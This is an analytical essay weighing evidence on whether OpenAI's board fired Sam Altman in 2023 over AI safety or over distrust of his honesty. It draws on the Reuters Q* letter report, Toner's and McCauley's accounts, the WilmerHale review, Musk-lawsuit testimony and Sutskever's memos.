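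Murati's message to Altman is the clearest sign from that week that the directors' concern about him had something to do with the technology itself. She had just spoken with them, and she told Altman that they had taken her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. She was also writing privately, so she had no need to reassure the public.

But these are her words, not the directors', and she wrote them in a hurry to someone she was trying to bring back. They also do not explain what the directors thought was wrong with Altman. People might not want someone in control of AGI because he would build it too fast, or because they could not believe what he told them about it. The message fits a disagreement over safety, but it fits at least as well with distrust of Altman that mattered because safety was at stake.

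### Why the directors said so little

The directors were reluctant to explain themselves even to OpenAI's executives, who gave them a 30-minute ultimatum, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book about Altman.

The directors gave few details partly because they had reportedly received legal advice not to. This would have been fairly ordinary advice, because Altman could have sued over a specific accusation that they could not prove, while a vague statement about candour was much harder to challenge. A lawyer had also warned the directors about their own liability, and Altman texted Murati to ask what he should do if the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

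The directors were also negotiating with Altman over what to say in public. Bloomberg reported that he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while he was trying to get another director removed. The directors worried that this would make the incident look like the only reason for the firing, when they thought there were deeper problems. Altman wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, which the directors refused to give.

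The board may also have wanted to protect its sources. Some employees had been wary of approaching the board because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Murati, one of the most important sources, could have told staff herself that she had raised concerns about Altman. Toner testified in 2026 that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind."

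The directors apparently did not expect to have to explain the firing in detail. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, which is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in Friday's announcement.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the board's silence. One LessWrong commenter argued that the directors would have given their reason if it could have won back the staff, so it was probably a worry about safety that most employees did not share. One could just as easily argue that the directors cannot have believed Altman was endangering humanity, because they would have warned the public.

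Neither argument is strong, because legal advice, frightened informants and a negotiation over wording would likely have kept the directors quiet whatever their reasons were. Suppose there was an 80% chance that they would say this little if they had fired Altman over a safety dispute, and a 70% chance if they had fired him for dishonesty unrelated to safety. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of a safety dispute at 80 ÷ (80 + 70), or about 53%. With the two figures swapped, it would be about 47%.

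## The reported letter about Q*

While the directors kept quiet, other people offered explanations for the firing. On 22 November, the day after the deal for Altman's return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery came from Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning.

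A letter like this would be better evidence of a safety dispute than anything the directors said that week, because it would date from before the vote, concern a specific technology and come from people who understood it. But it would show only what the directors had heard, not what they thought of it, and nobody has made the letter public.

### What Reuters had and did not have

The Reuters article *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They called the letter and the algorithm a key development before the firing, but also said the letter was one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances.

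Reuters could not get a copy of the letter or verify what Q* was able to do. The researchers who supposedly wrote the letter did not respond to requests for comment, and the sources did not specify which dangers it described.

The article ended with a remark Altman made at the Asia-Pacific summit the day before the board fired him. He said he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. He may well have meant Q*, but he did not name it, and chief executives often hint at breakthroughs.

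Reuters changed the story at least twice within a day, and the changes affect how much it proves. Reuters first reported that Mira Murati had told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions", according to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023). The original headline made the same claim and survives as the title of a LessWrong thread, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*. In a revised version, one source said only that Murati had mentioned Q* and had told employees that a letter went to the board before that weekend's events. By early on 23 November, Tong and colleagues had revised the story again to say that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and a letter in an internal message after Reuters contacted the company. They still attributed this to one source, and they added a spokesperson's statement that Murati's message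 had alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

In the first version, Murati, a senior executive, was saying why the board fired Altman, but by the last version she confirmed at most that a letter existed. If OpenAI's account of her message is right, she did not confirm even that. Reuters would have asked the company about a letter, Murati would have repeated this to staff when telling them what the coming story was about, and someone would then have told Reuters that she had mentioned a letter.

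Another change made the story more relevant to AI safety. The later version says the board's grievances included "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". This is almost exactly a safety dispute, and the claim could be true even if there was no letter. However, the article does not say which directors had these concerns, and the claim conflicts with Emmett Shear's statement that the board supported commercialising OpenAI's models.

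Some of the edits look like ordinary corrections. Reuters replaced a loose definition of AGI ("AI systems that are smarter than humans") with one closer to OpenAI's charter. It also changed its statement that researchers "sent" the board a letter to say that they "wrote" one. The new wording would fit a letter that never arrived, but the change is probably stylistic. The later version also mentions an "AI scientist" team, which OpenAI had formed from two older groups to improve its models' reasoning and eventually do scientific work. Researchers had raised concerns about this team too, though it is unclear whether they did so in the letter.

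Other outlets made stronger claims than Reuters when they repeated the story. The next morning, Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that the letter had "reignited tensions" over whether Altman was moving too fast, a claim Reuters had not made.

### The denials

The Verge published a denial that same night. Its unnamed source, who was familiar with the matter, said that no letter about a breakthrough of this kind had ever reached the board. The source also said that OpenAI's research progress had played no role in the firing.

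The Verge also wrote that an OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, had "refuted" the claim about Murati. One commenter in the LessWrong thread objected, with some justification, that Bolton had not refuted it. Bolton said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. This contradicts the claim that Murati blamed the letter for the firing, but it doesn't show whether the letter existed.

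OpenAI later went further, when a spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns did not precipitate the board's actions, according to an extract that another commenter posted in the thread. The spokesperson seems to have assumed that some researchers had concerns, but may have just been using the reporter's terms. By then Altman was running the company again, and most of the directors who could have confirmed or denied the letter's influence had left. The spokesperson had an obvious reason to play down the letter and no special knowledge of what Toner or McCauley had been thinking.

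In an interview with The Verge on 29 November, republished as *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”*, Altman was asked about the model, but not about the letter. He said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". Some people took this as a confession, and BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* inferred that the concerns in the letter were real. That reads far too much into the word "leak". The word suggests that something true had got out, but the project's existence would be enough to explain it.

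In the same interview, when asked whether OpenAI's approach to safety would change as a result of that month's events, Murati answered, "No. This has nothing to do with safety." But a few minutes earlier, when the interviewer was pressing Altman about the firing, she had said, "We don't know. You'd have to ask Ilya that." If she did not know the reason for the firing, she could not be sure that safety was irrelevant.

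Helen Toner, who was in a better position to know, wrote on X the same day that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company. In the same post, she responded to "speculation" by denying that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. She did not mention Q*, but the Reuters story was a week old and she almost certainly knew about it.

There is good evidence that Q* existed, but little that researchers wrote to the board about it, and even less that their letter helped persuade the directors to fire Altman. People who discuss the Reuters story often conflate these three claims.

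### What Q* was

OpenAI almost certainly had a project called Q*. Two people familiar with it told The Atlantic that the company had been working on the algorithm and had tried it on mathematical problems, but they doubted that it was impressive enough to cause existential dread. The Information reported that the model could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Its reporters called their story "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. The Decoder pointed out that they had reported the technical advance but not the letter.

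One of Reuters' sources said that Q* needed vast computing resources and performed only at the level of grade-school students, but did well enough on tests at that level to make researchers very optimistic about its future.

School mathematics can be hard for language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which is why a system that could do it might excite or even frighten people. Unlike calculators, these models produce text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in the text they learned from. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors* explains that "5 + 6 = 11" will have appeared thousands of times in that text, but a particular long calculation probably never has. The model has to break the calculation into steps and get each of them right.

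Mistakes add up quickly over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 60% of ten-step problems (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) but fewer than 1% of hundred-step problems, assuming its mistakes are independent and a single mistake spoils the answer. With 99% accuracy per step, the figures rise to about 90% and 37%. Writing a computer program or planning an experiment poses the same difficulty, so a method that made long chains of reasoning reliable could be useful well beyond mathematics. Mathematics is convenient for developing such a method because a computer can easily check the final answer.

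OpenAI had already published research on this problem. It had released 8,500 grade-school word problems, along with a technique in which a language model writes 100 solutions to a problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the most promising one. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger working alone. In May 2023, OpenAI reported better results on harder problems with a verifier that judged every step instead of the whole solution. This method was laborious because OpenAI had to pay people to assess 800,000 steps.

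Some problems require more than step-by-step reasoning. Someone planning the seating for a wedding may make sensible choices for the first three tables, then find that nobody left can sit together and have to go back and try something else. Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind had proposed letting a language model do this by exploring several branching lines of reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, had searched through possible moves in a similar way. Understanding AI guessed that Q* combined a language model with this kind of search, and that OpenAI hoped to train the combination by trial and error.

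Outside observers thought the name might refer to Q-learning or A* (pronounced "A-star"). Q-learning is a way for a program to learn by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Researchers commonly write Q* for the best possible version of these estimates, so the name could be standard notation. A*, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* also discusses, is a method of finding the shortest route through a network such as a road map. It adds the distance covered on each route to an estimate of the distance left, and keeps extending the route with the lowest total. Both are guesses, though either technique would fit a system that searches for good chains of reasoning.

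Press reports in 2024 linked Q* to a later OpenAI project code-named Strawberry, and Strawberry to o1, a model OpenAI released that September. The model works through a problem at length before answering. If these reports are right, the researchers who thought Q* was important had good judgement. The leading models of 2026 can solve research-level mathematics, and grade-school problems are no longer a good test of them.

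None of this shows whether Q* frightened the board. OpenAI later sold o1 to the public without catastrophe, but the directors could not have known in November 2023 that this would happen. The later success of reasoning models also doesn't show that anyone on the board foresaw it.

### Whether researchers wrote to the board

The evidence for the letter comes from Reuters' two anonymous sources. They may have known about it independently, or one may have heard about it from the other. The Verge had only one source against it, but counting sources does not help much because we do not know how close any of them were to the board.

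They could all have been telling the truth. Researchers might have written a letter and never sent it, or sent it to one director who did not pass it on. The Verge's source denied only that the board had received a letter "about such a breakthrough", so the researchers might also have mentioned Q* in a letter that was mainly about something else. The source would have needed to know what each director had received to rule out all these possibilities.

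No researcher appears to have come forward to say they wrote the letter. This is a little surprising, because several safety researchers later left OpenAI and criticised it in public. They may have worried about confidentiality agreements, or people who stayed may have written it. It is quite plausible that some employees put worries about Q* in writing, because researchers at AI companies often disagree about risk. But without a copy, an author or a director who remembers reading it, we should not treat the letter as an established fact.

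### Whether it influenced the vote

As OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever almost certainly knew about Q*, one of the company's main research projects, before the letter. If any of the four directors learned something new from it, it was most likely Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo. Sutskever's likely knowledge of the project also weakens the theory that the board fired Altman for hiding Q* from it, because Sutskever was one of the directors who voted against Altman.

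The order of events also counts against the theory that the letter set off the firing. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his 2025 deposition, recorded in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had already discussed those concerns with the three independent directors when they asked him for supporting screenshots. He included screenshots in a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. By the time he sent it, he thought the board should fire Altman. A letter about a recent breakthrough could have made the directors more determined or led them to act sooner, but it did not start the process.

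Later descriptions of the evidence against Altman also concern his honesty. The New Yorker called the memos that Sutskever and others compiled "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", not any single action, had led to the firing, as Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that one alarming letter was decisive.

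The letter does not appear to have come up in the reported testimony as a reason for the firing. Its absence matters because Elon Musk had been looking for such a reason. *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that two days after the Reuters story, Musk wrote on X that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam" and asked what it was. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. They were trying to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and a written warning from its researchers that the directors had taken seriously would have been very useful to them.

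Such a letter would have made the directors' decision much easier to defend. After the decision failed and many people called it reckless, the directors could have said that OpenAI's own scientists had warned them of a danger to humanity. Their silence in November 2023 proves little, but Q* was publicly known after the Reuters story, and a director could have mentioned a warning later without naming anyone or giving technical details.

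This argument is limited because witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask, and memories fade. A director who had read the letter and found it mildly worrying might not think it worth mentioning years later. So the lack of later evidence counts heavily against the letter being a main reason for the firing, but only slightly against it having a small influence on one director. Under the voting rules, even a small influence could have mattered if that director was undecided, though there is no evidence that any of the four was wavering because of Q*.

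Q* could also have affected the directors without a letter, by making very powerful AI seem closer. McCauley testified in 2026 that the board had come to doubt whether it was really overseeing the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A director who knew about Q* might well have expected the stakes to rise. But her complaint, as reported, was that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". This is much more consistent with safety being the reason that trust mattered than with a disagreement with Altman about a dangerous discovery.

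## What the directors and the outside review said afterwards

After Altman returned to OpenAI, two of the four directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, explained the decision in more detail and said they had stopped believing what he told them. The lawyers who reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board also attributed it to a loss of trust, according to the company's summary of their findings. Both accounts are strong evidence that a safety dispute did not cause the firing, but they are weaker evidence against the other two versions of the safety claim.

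### Toner's first explanations

When Toner denied on X that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down, she wrote "we", so she was speaking for all four of them. But her denial was fairly narrow, because directors who were happy with the overall speed of OpenAI's work could still have objected to one particular release, or to how carefully the company tested its models.

Toner went further about a week later, in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she said the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. Taken literally, this would rule out every version of the safety claim except perhaps safety as the stakes. But this is Robison's paraphrase of the Journal's interview, and Toner would not discuss details of what led to the firing. She may have meant only that the directors had not quarrelled with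 Altman about how dangerous the technology was. Six months later, she listed inaccurate information about safety among her complaints.

Toner also had a reason to play down the role of safety in the firing, because critics at the time, including the early OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, were accusing the directors of letting effective altruism get in the way of AI's benefits. But the board had blamed a lack of candour from the start, before the criticism began, so she had not invented that explanation in response.

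The Journal also reported, citing anonymous sources, that Toner and Altman had often clashed since she joined the board in 2021. If so, she might also have had a personal grievance, but that would not explain why three other directors voted to fire him in November 2023.

### The TED AI Show interview

Toner gave a much fuller account on the podcast The TED AI Show, released on 28 May 2024, in her first long interview since the outside review ended. She had recorded it a few weeks earlier, according to a post of hers that Fortune (2024) reproduced. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript of the part about the firing.

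Toner said that Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She gave four examples:

- Nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
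- He gave the board inaccurate information, more than once, about the company's few formal safety processes.
- He lied to other directors in an attempt to push Toner off the board, after she had co-written a research paper that he disliked.

Only the complaint about safety processes is clearly about safety. The complaint about ChatGPT could be, since directors who don't know about a launch can't ask whether it is safe. But Toner used the launch as an example of Altman withholding information from the board, and she did not say that ChatGPT was dangerous or that the board would have delayed it. She presumably meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI when she said "the board", because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and almost certainly knew about the launch.

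According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified at the 2026 trial that she had not been surprised to find out about the launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board not being well informed. This supports her claim of a pattern. It also suggests that the launch was not a turning point, and the board kept Altman for another year.

The Startup Fund complaint is about Altman's finances and his independence as a director. His ownership of the fund does not prove that he had a financial interest in OpenAI, because someone can own a fund on paper without profiting from it. But OpenAI limited directors' financial stakes, so the other directors needed to know about anything that might count as a stake.

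One of Toner's four examples concerns safety, or two if we include ChatGPT. This count is a poor guide to how much safety mattered to the directors. Toner said she could not share all her examples, and that she could discuss the one involving her paper because the press had already covered it widely. The directors might also have found one false statement about safety more worrying than several about other things.

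Toner said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for each example, but that "after years of this kind of thing" all four directors concluded that they could not believe him. She did not claim that any of the examples was decisive, and she later testified that there was "no one single cause", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to* (2026). If this is right, the inaccurate information about safety contributed to her vote, but she would probably have voted the same way without it.

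### What changed in October 2023

Complaints from two executives help explain why the directors acted when they did, after years of distrust. Toner said the directors were already trying to improve the board's structures and processes when the executives began describing their own experiences with Altman, mostly in October 2023. The executives said they could not trust him and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent the directors screenshots and documents. They also thought he would not change and that feedback was pointless.

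Such complaints could lead a board that already distrusted its chief executive to fire him at any company. A board that thinks its chief executive can improve might try new procedures or a warning, but the executives were telling this board that neither would work. Toner said the directors then discussed the matter intensively for several weeks. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

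She added that the executives had since tried to "minimize" what they had said. Transformer takes this to refer to Mira Murati, who had played down her concerns after the New York Times reported them. The directors may still have acted on what they heard in October, even if the executives later regretted saying it.

One of the executives' complaints was that Altman was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI. Like Murati's text message about his "hand on agi", this complaint suggests that distrust of Altman was greater because of what the company was building. But building AGI was OpenAI's purpose, so "leading the company to AGI" may just have been how its executives described the chief executive's job.

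Toner's own comments are similarly mixed. She called the loss of trust a "completely unworkable place to be in as a board", especially for a board that was supposed to provide independent oversight rather than just help the chief executive to raise money. The first point would apply to an ordinary company. The second is about OpenAI's unusual board, but it concerns the directors' duties rather than the danger of AI. Still, they had those duties partly because OpenAI's founders thought AI might be dangerous.

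Toner also argued that people had complained about Altman long before OpenAI. She said that he had been fired from his previous job, at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and that managers at his first company, Loopt, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him. Toner was citing reports published after November 2023, so these episodes may not have been among the board's reasons for firing him. But if she is right about them, people with no particular concern about AI had reached a view of him similar to the board's.

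Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to the outside review and to the employees who had asked for Altman's return. Transformer noted that he did not address her specific claims.

### The exchange in The Economist

Two days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's experience showed why AI companies could not be left to govern themselves. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they stood by the firing because the board was supposed to supervise OpenAI independently and safeguard its "public-interest mission". According to BGR, they also wrote that senior leaders had come to the board with "grave concerns", including that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

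In the passage most important to the safety claim, quoted by The Decoder, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's behaviour had, among other things, "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". This could mean that Altman undermined the board's oversight of the protocols by giving it bad information about them, or that he undermined the protocols themselves. The second reading is closer to a safety dispute, because it would mean that he was making OpenAI less careful.

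The first reading is more likely. In the podcast, Toner complained that inaccurate information had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the safety processes were working, but she did not say that they were working badly.

The Decoder went further and described the firing as a direct response to the for-profit company's failure to serve the nonprofit's goal. But the passage it quotes is about the board losing its ability to uphold the mission. A board could lose its ability to check whether a company was keeping to its mission even if the company was keeping to it.

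Toner and McCauley also described Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for self-governance. Both happened after the board fired Altman in November 2023, so neither can have been a reason for that decision. A reader could easily misread this part of the article as saying that the directors fired him for neglecting safety.

The article is still useful evidence about Toner and McCauley's motives, because their incentives had changed. In late 2023, Toner had good reason to deny that she was trying to slow AI down. By the end of May 2024, safety staff were leaving OpenAI and she and McCauley were arguing for regulation, so saying that they had tried to stop a reckless chief executive would have helped their case. Their main complaint was still that he had undermined the board's oversight, which makes Toner's earlier denial more believable.

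Taylor and Larry Summers, the other new director, replied in The Economist on 30 May. According to Kachwala, they rejected the allegation that concerns about AI safety had "necessitated" the firing. They cited the outside review and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

Taylor and Summers may well have been reporting what they saw, but they had not seen the events in dispute, and their own experience of Altman is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board. A chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour is likely to be more careful with the next set of directors. Altman had also negotiated the terms of his return, and Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to him.

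They did answer the complaint about ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been available for eight months before ChatGPT launched. They added that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Altman hid a major decision from the board, since OpenAI did not expect the launch to be a major event. It also weakens any suggestion that the launch was reckless, because the underlying model was already in use. But Taylor and Summers did not deny that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner complained about how little the directors knew, and a launch can matter to directors even if nobody expects it to succeed.

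Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, defended Toner in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that the old board had agreed to Altman's return because it did not see a safety problem serious enough to justify ending the company. He meant this to show the directors' good faith, but it also counts against the more dramatic accounts of the safety dispute. Directors who believed that Altman was about to release something catastrophic would probably not have handed OpenAI back to him to keep it in business.

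### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers had overseen the review they cited. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor announced the choice in an update to his and Altman's messages to staff. WilmerHale conducted the review from December 2023 to March 2024. It examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives and the old board's members and advisers.

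According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, WilmerHale attributed the decision to fire Altman to a breakdown in his relationship with the board and a loss of trust. OpenAI wrote that concerns about "product safety or security" had not led to the decision. It also ruled out concerns about how fast the company was developing AI, about its finances, and about what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

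WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. This finding concerns what the directors believed, not whether Altman had been less than candid. Taylor told reporters the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

The review was less favorable to the directors in other respects. It found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that they had the authority to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That conclusion has no bearing on their motive, because directors can fire someone for dishonesty even when they are not obliged to, though Altman's supporters could take it as vindication.

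According to the summary, the directors also believed that firing Altman would ease "internal management challenges". This fits Toner's account of the executives' complaints and is a more ordinary reason to fire a chief executive than anything to do with AGI.

### How much weight the review deserves

WilmerHale had far better evidence than any journalist or commentator at the time. But OpenAI did not publish a report, and people involved in the review later said that nobody had written one and that the lawyers had instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Outsiders therefore cannot check which documents the lawyers relied on, how they dealt with conflicting accounts or how confident they were about the directors' motives. Toner and McCauley complained in their article that the findings were not available to employees, the press or the public.

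The summary also came from OpenAI, which had an interest in its contents. The company announced the findings together with its full confidence in Altman and his return to the board. It would have been awkward to add that the previous directors had fired him over the safety of its products. Some people close to the review complained that it was too narrow, and one employee said that the investigators had shown little interest in the history of Altman's integrity. Lawyers involved in the review defended it as independent and careful.

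These are good reasons not to treat the summary as conclusive, but they matter less for its finding about the pace of development. Toner, one of Altman's harshest critics, had no reason to protect OpenAI, and she had already said that the directors were not trying to slow the company down. Since she and OpenAI agree on this point despite their bitter dispute, it is probably true.

The finding is much less useful for judging whether the board fired Altman partly for dishonesty about safety. Brad Lightcap's denial covered OpenAI's safety practices, but WilmerHale's finding, as OpenAI worded it, covers concerns about "product safety". Read broadly, that phrase could include bad information about reviews, but that is not its obvious meaning.

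OpenAI also excluded concerns about the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not concerns about Altman's statements to his own directors, which Toner complained about.

It is even harder to use this wording to rule out that the directors took the loss of trust seriously because of AI safety, since they could have done so without being concerned about the safety of a current product. "A loss of trust" describes what happened but not why the directors thought it was serious enough to fire Altman.

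OpenAI also summarised the reasons of "the prior Board" as a whole, not those of each of the four directors. The finding could fairly describe the board's collective reason even if one director had been more worried about safety than the others. Under the voting rules, that director's worry could still have been necessary for the decision to fire Altman.

### Adam D'Angelo

Adam D'Angelo's reasons are the hardest of any director's to establish from public statements. He voted to fire Altman but then became a key figure in the negotiations that brought Altman back, according to Bloomberg's *A profile of Adam D'Angelo*. He stayed on the board afterwards and has said little in public about his vote.

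A week after Altman's return, *OpenAI’s board needs to say something* (2023) criticised the board's silence as "growing quite loud". The following year, Mehta's *An interview with Quora CEO Adam D'Angelo* covered Quora's AI tools and its relationship with OpenAI. D'Angelo had practical reasons to be discreet. As a director, he still had to work with Altman, and criticising him publicly would have reopened the crisis.

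Toner, who took part in the board's discussions, said that "all four of us" had stopped believing Altman, which is direct evidence about D'Angelo. D'Angelo was on the board when OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings and could have objected if they misrepresented him. His silence is weak evidence that they did not, because he was silent about nearly everything else too.

D'Angelo's decision to stay on the board makes sense if he had lost trust in Altman but thought better oversight could repair it. It makes less sense if he believed Altman was dangerously reckless, although he might have stayed to keep an eye on him. D'Angelo also had a possible motive unrelated to safety or honesty, because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, competed with ChatGPT. There is no good evidence that he acted on it. But if he did have a reason of his own, it was probably as necessary to the firing as any of the other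 directors' reasons, and Toner might not have known about it.

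## Internal documents and sworn testimony

The directors' public explanations came after the firing had failed, so documents from before the vote are a useful check on those explanations. Many of these documents became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sutskever, Toner and McCauley also had to answer questions under oath. The main complaints about Altman in both the documents and the testimony concern his honesty and management. But several remarks suggest that what OpenAI was trying to build made people mind his conduct more.

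### The lawsuit and the New Yorker investigation

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, and his lawyers took depositions (sworn interviews before a trial) in 2025. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

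The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. According to GeekWire, the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for their intended purpose, and whether Altman and others had unjustly enriched themselves. It did not have to decide why the board had fired Altman. Its verdict on 18 May was based on the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim.

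Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), so it would have helped him if the board had fired Altman for putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, as Bloomberg Government reports. Evidence that Altman was dishonest was also useful to Musk. His lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, and the judge had said that the case was partly about whether the jury believed the witnesses.

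According to GeekWire, the exhibits that came out in January were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. His lawyers would surely have wanted to use any message in which a director gave the speed of OpenAI's work as a reason to remove Altman, but none appears to have come out. This counts against a safety dispute, though the directors could have discussed the subject by phone.

When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, they asked whether Toner and McCauley came to board meetings in person and whether he considered them experts in AI safety. His lawyer objected to the second question, and Sutskever did not answer it. OpenAI's lawyers seemed more interested in showing that the directors were out of touch than in finding out why they had voted as they did.

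The other major source is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman's trustworthiness, published in The New Yorker in April 2026 and summarised by Semafor. Farrow and Marantz reviewed Sutskever's memos and interviewed more than a hundred people who knew how Altman did business. Their interviewees were not under oath and many were anonymous, but the reporters saw more of the memos than the public has.

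### Sutskever's memos

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever thought the independent directors' request for evidence had most likely come from D'Angelo, who had asked him whether he had screenshots. This is one of the few clues to D'Angelo's thinking before the vote. It suggests that he took the complaints seriously, although he might also have asked for proof because he doubted them.

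Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Some of the memo's images were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to keep anyone from noticing activity on company devices.

Accounts of the length of the memos differ. The one that lawyers showed Sutskever at his deposition has 52 pages, while Farrow and Marantz describe about 70 pages of workplace messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text. The simplest explanation is that the 52 pages are about Altman and the rest are about Greg Brockman, because Sutskever testified that he had also written a memo criticising Brockman. A judge later ordered him to hand that one over, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).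 (MLex names Brockman as its author, but this is a mistake.)

The memo about Altman begins with a list of alleged patterns in his behaviour, the first of which is "Lying". OpenAI's lawyers referred to several later sections by page number during the deposition, which shows roughly where each one appears. Two of the people involved, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, a rival AI company.

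| Page of the memo | Allegation | Type of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, including creating chaos and starting too many projects | Management |
| 4 | Altman lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review | Safety and honesty |
| 13–14 | Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | Management |
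| 21 | Altman told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about plans for running the company | Management and honesty |
| 37 | Altman subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him feedback | Personal conduct |

Only one of these five allegations concerns safety. It comes early in the memo, so Sutskever may have thought it was especially important. Farrow and Marantz also write that the memos accuse Altman of deceiving people about internal safety protocols. But the allegation is that he lied about a review, not that he released a dangerous model, and none of the known sections is about OpenAI moving too fast. The memo is therefore much stronger evidence that Altman was fired over dishonesty about safety than that he was fired over a disagreement about it.

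However, the mix of topics may reflect Murati's concerns more than Sutskever's. He testified that most or all of his screenshots came from her, and an executive's file on her boss would naturally be mostly about management. Screenshots can also show that Altman told two people different things, but they can hardly show that he would be a bad person to control AGI. If that was Sutskever's main worry, he might still have filled the memo with small contradictions because he could prove them.

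The memos themselves contain some sign of such a worry. According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever seemed concerned in one of them about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". This is a complaint about honesty, but also about who should be in charge of a powerful technology, which is close to a concern that dishonesty would put safety at risk. Sutskever wrote it before the vote, when he had no failed decision to justify.

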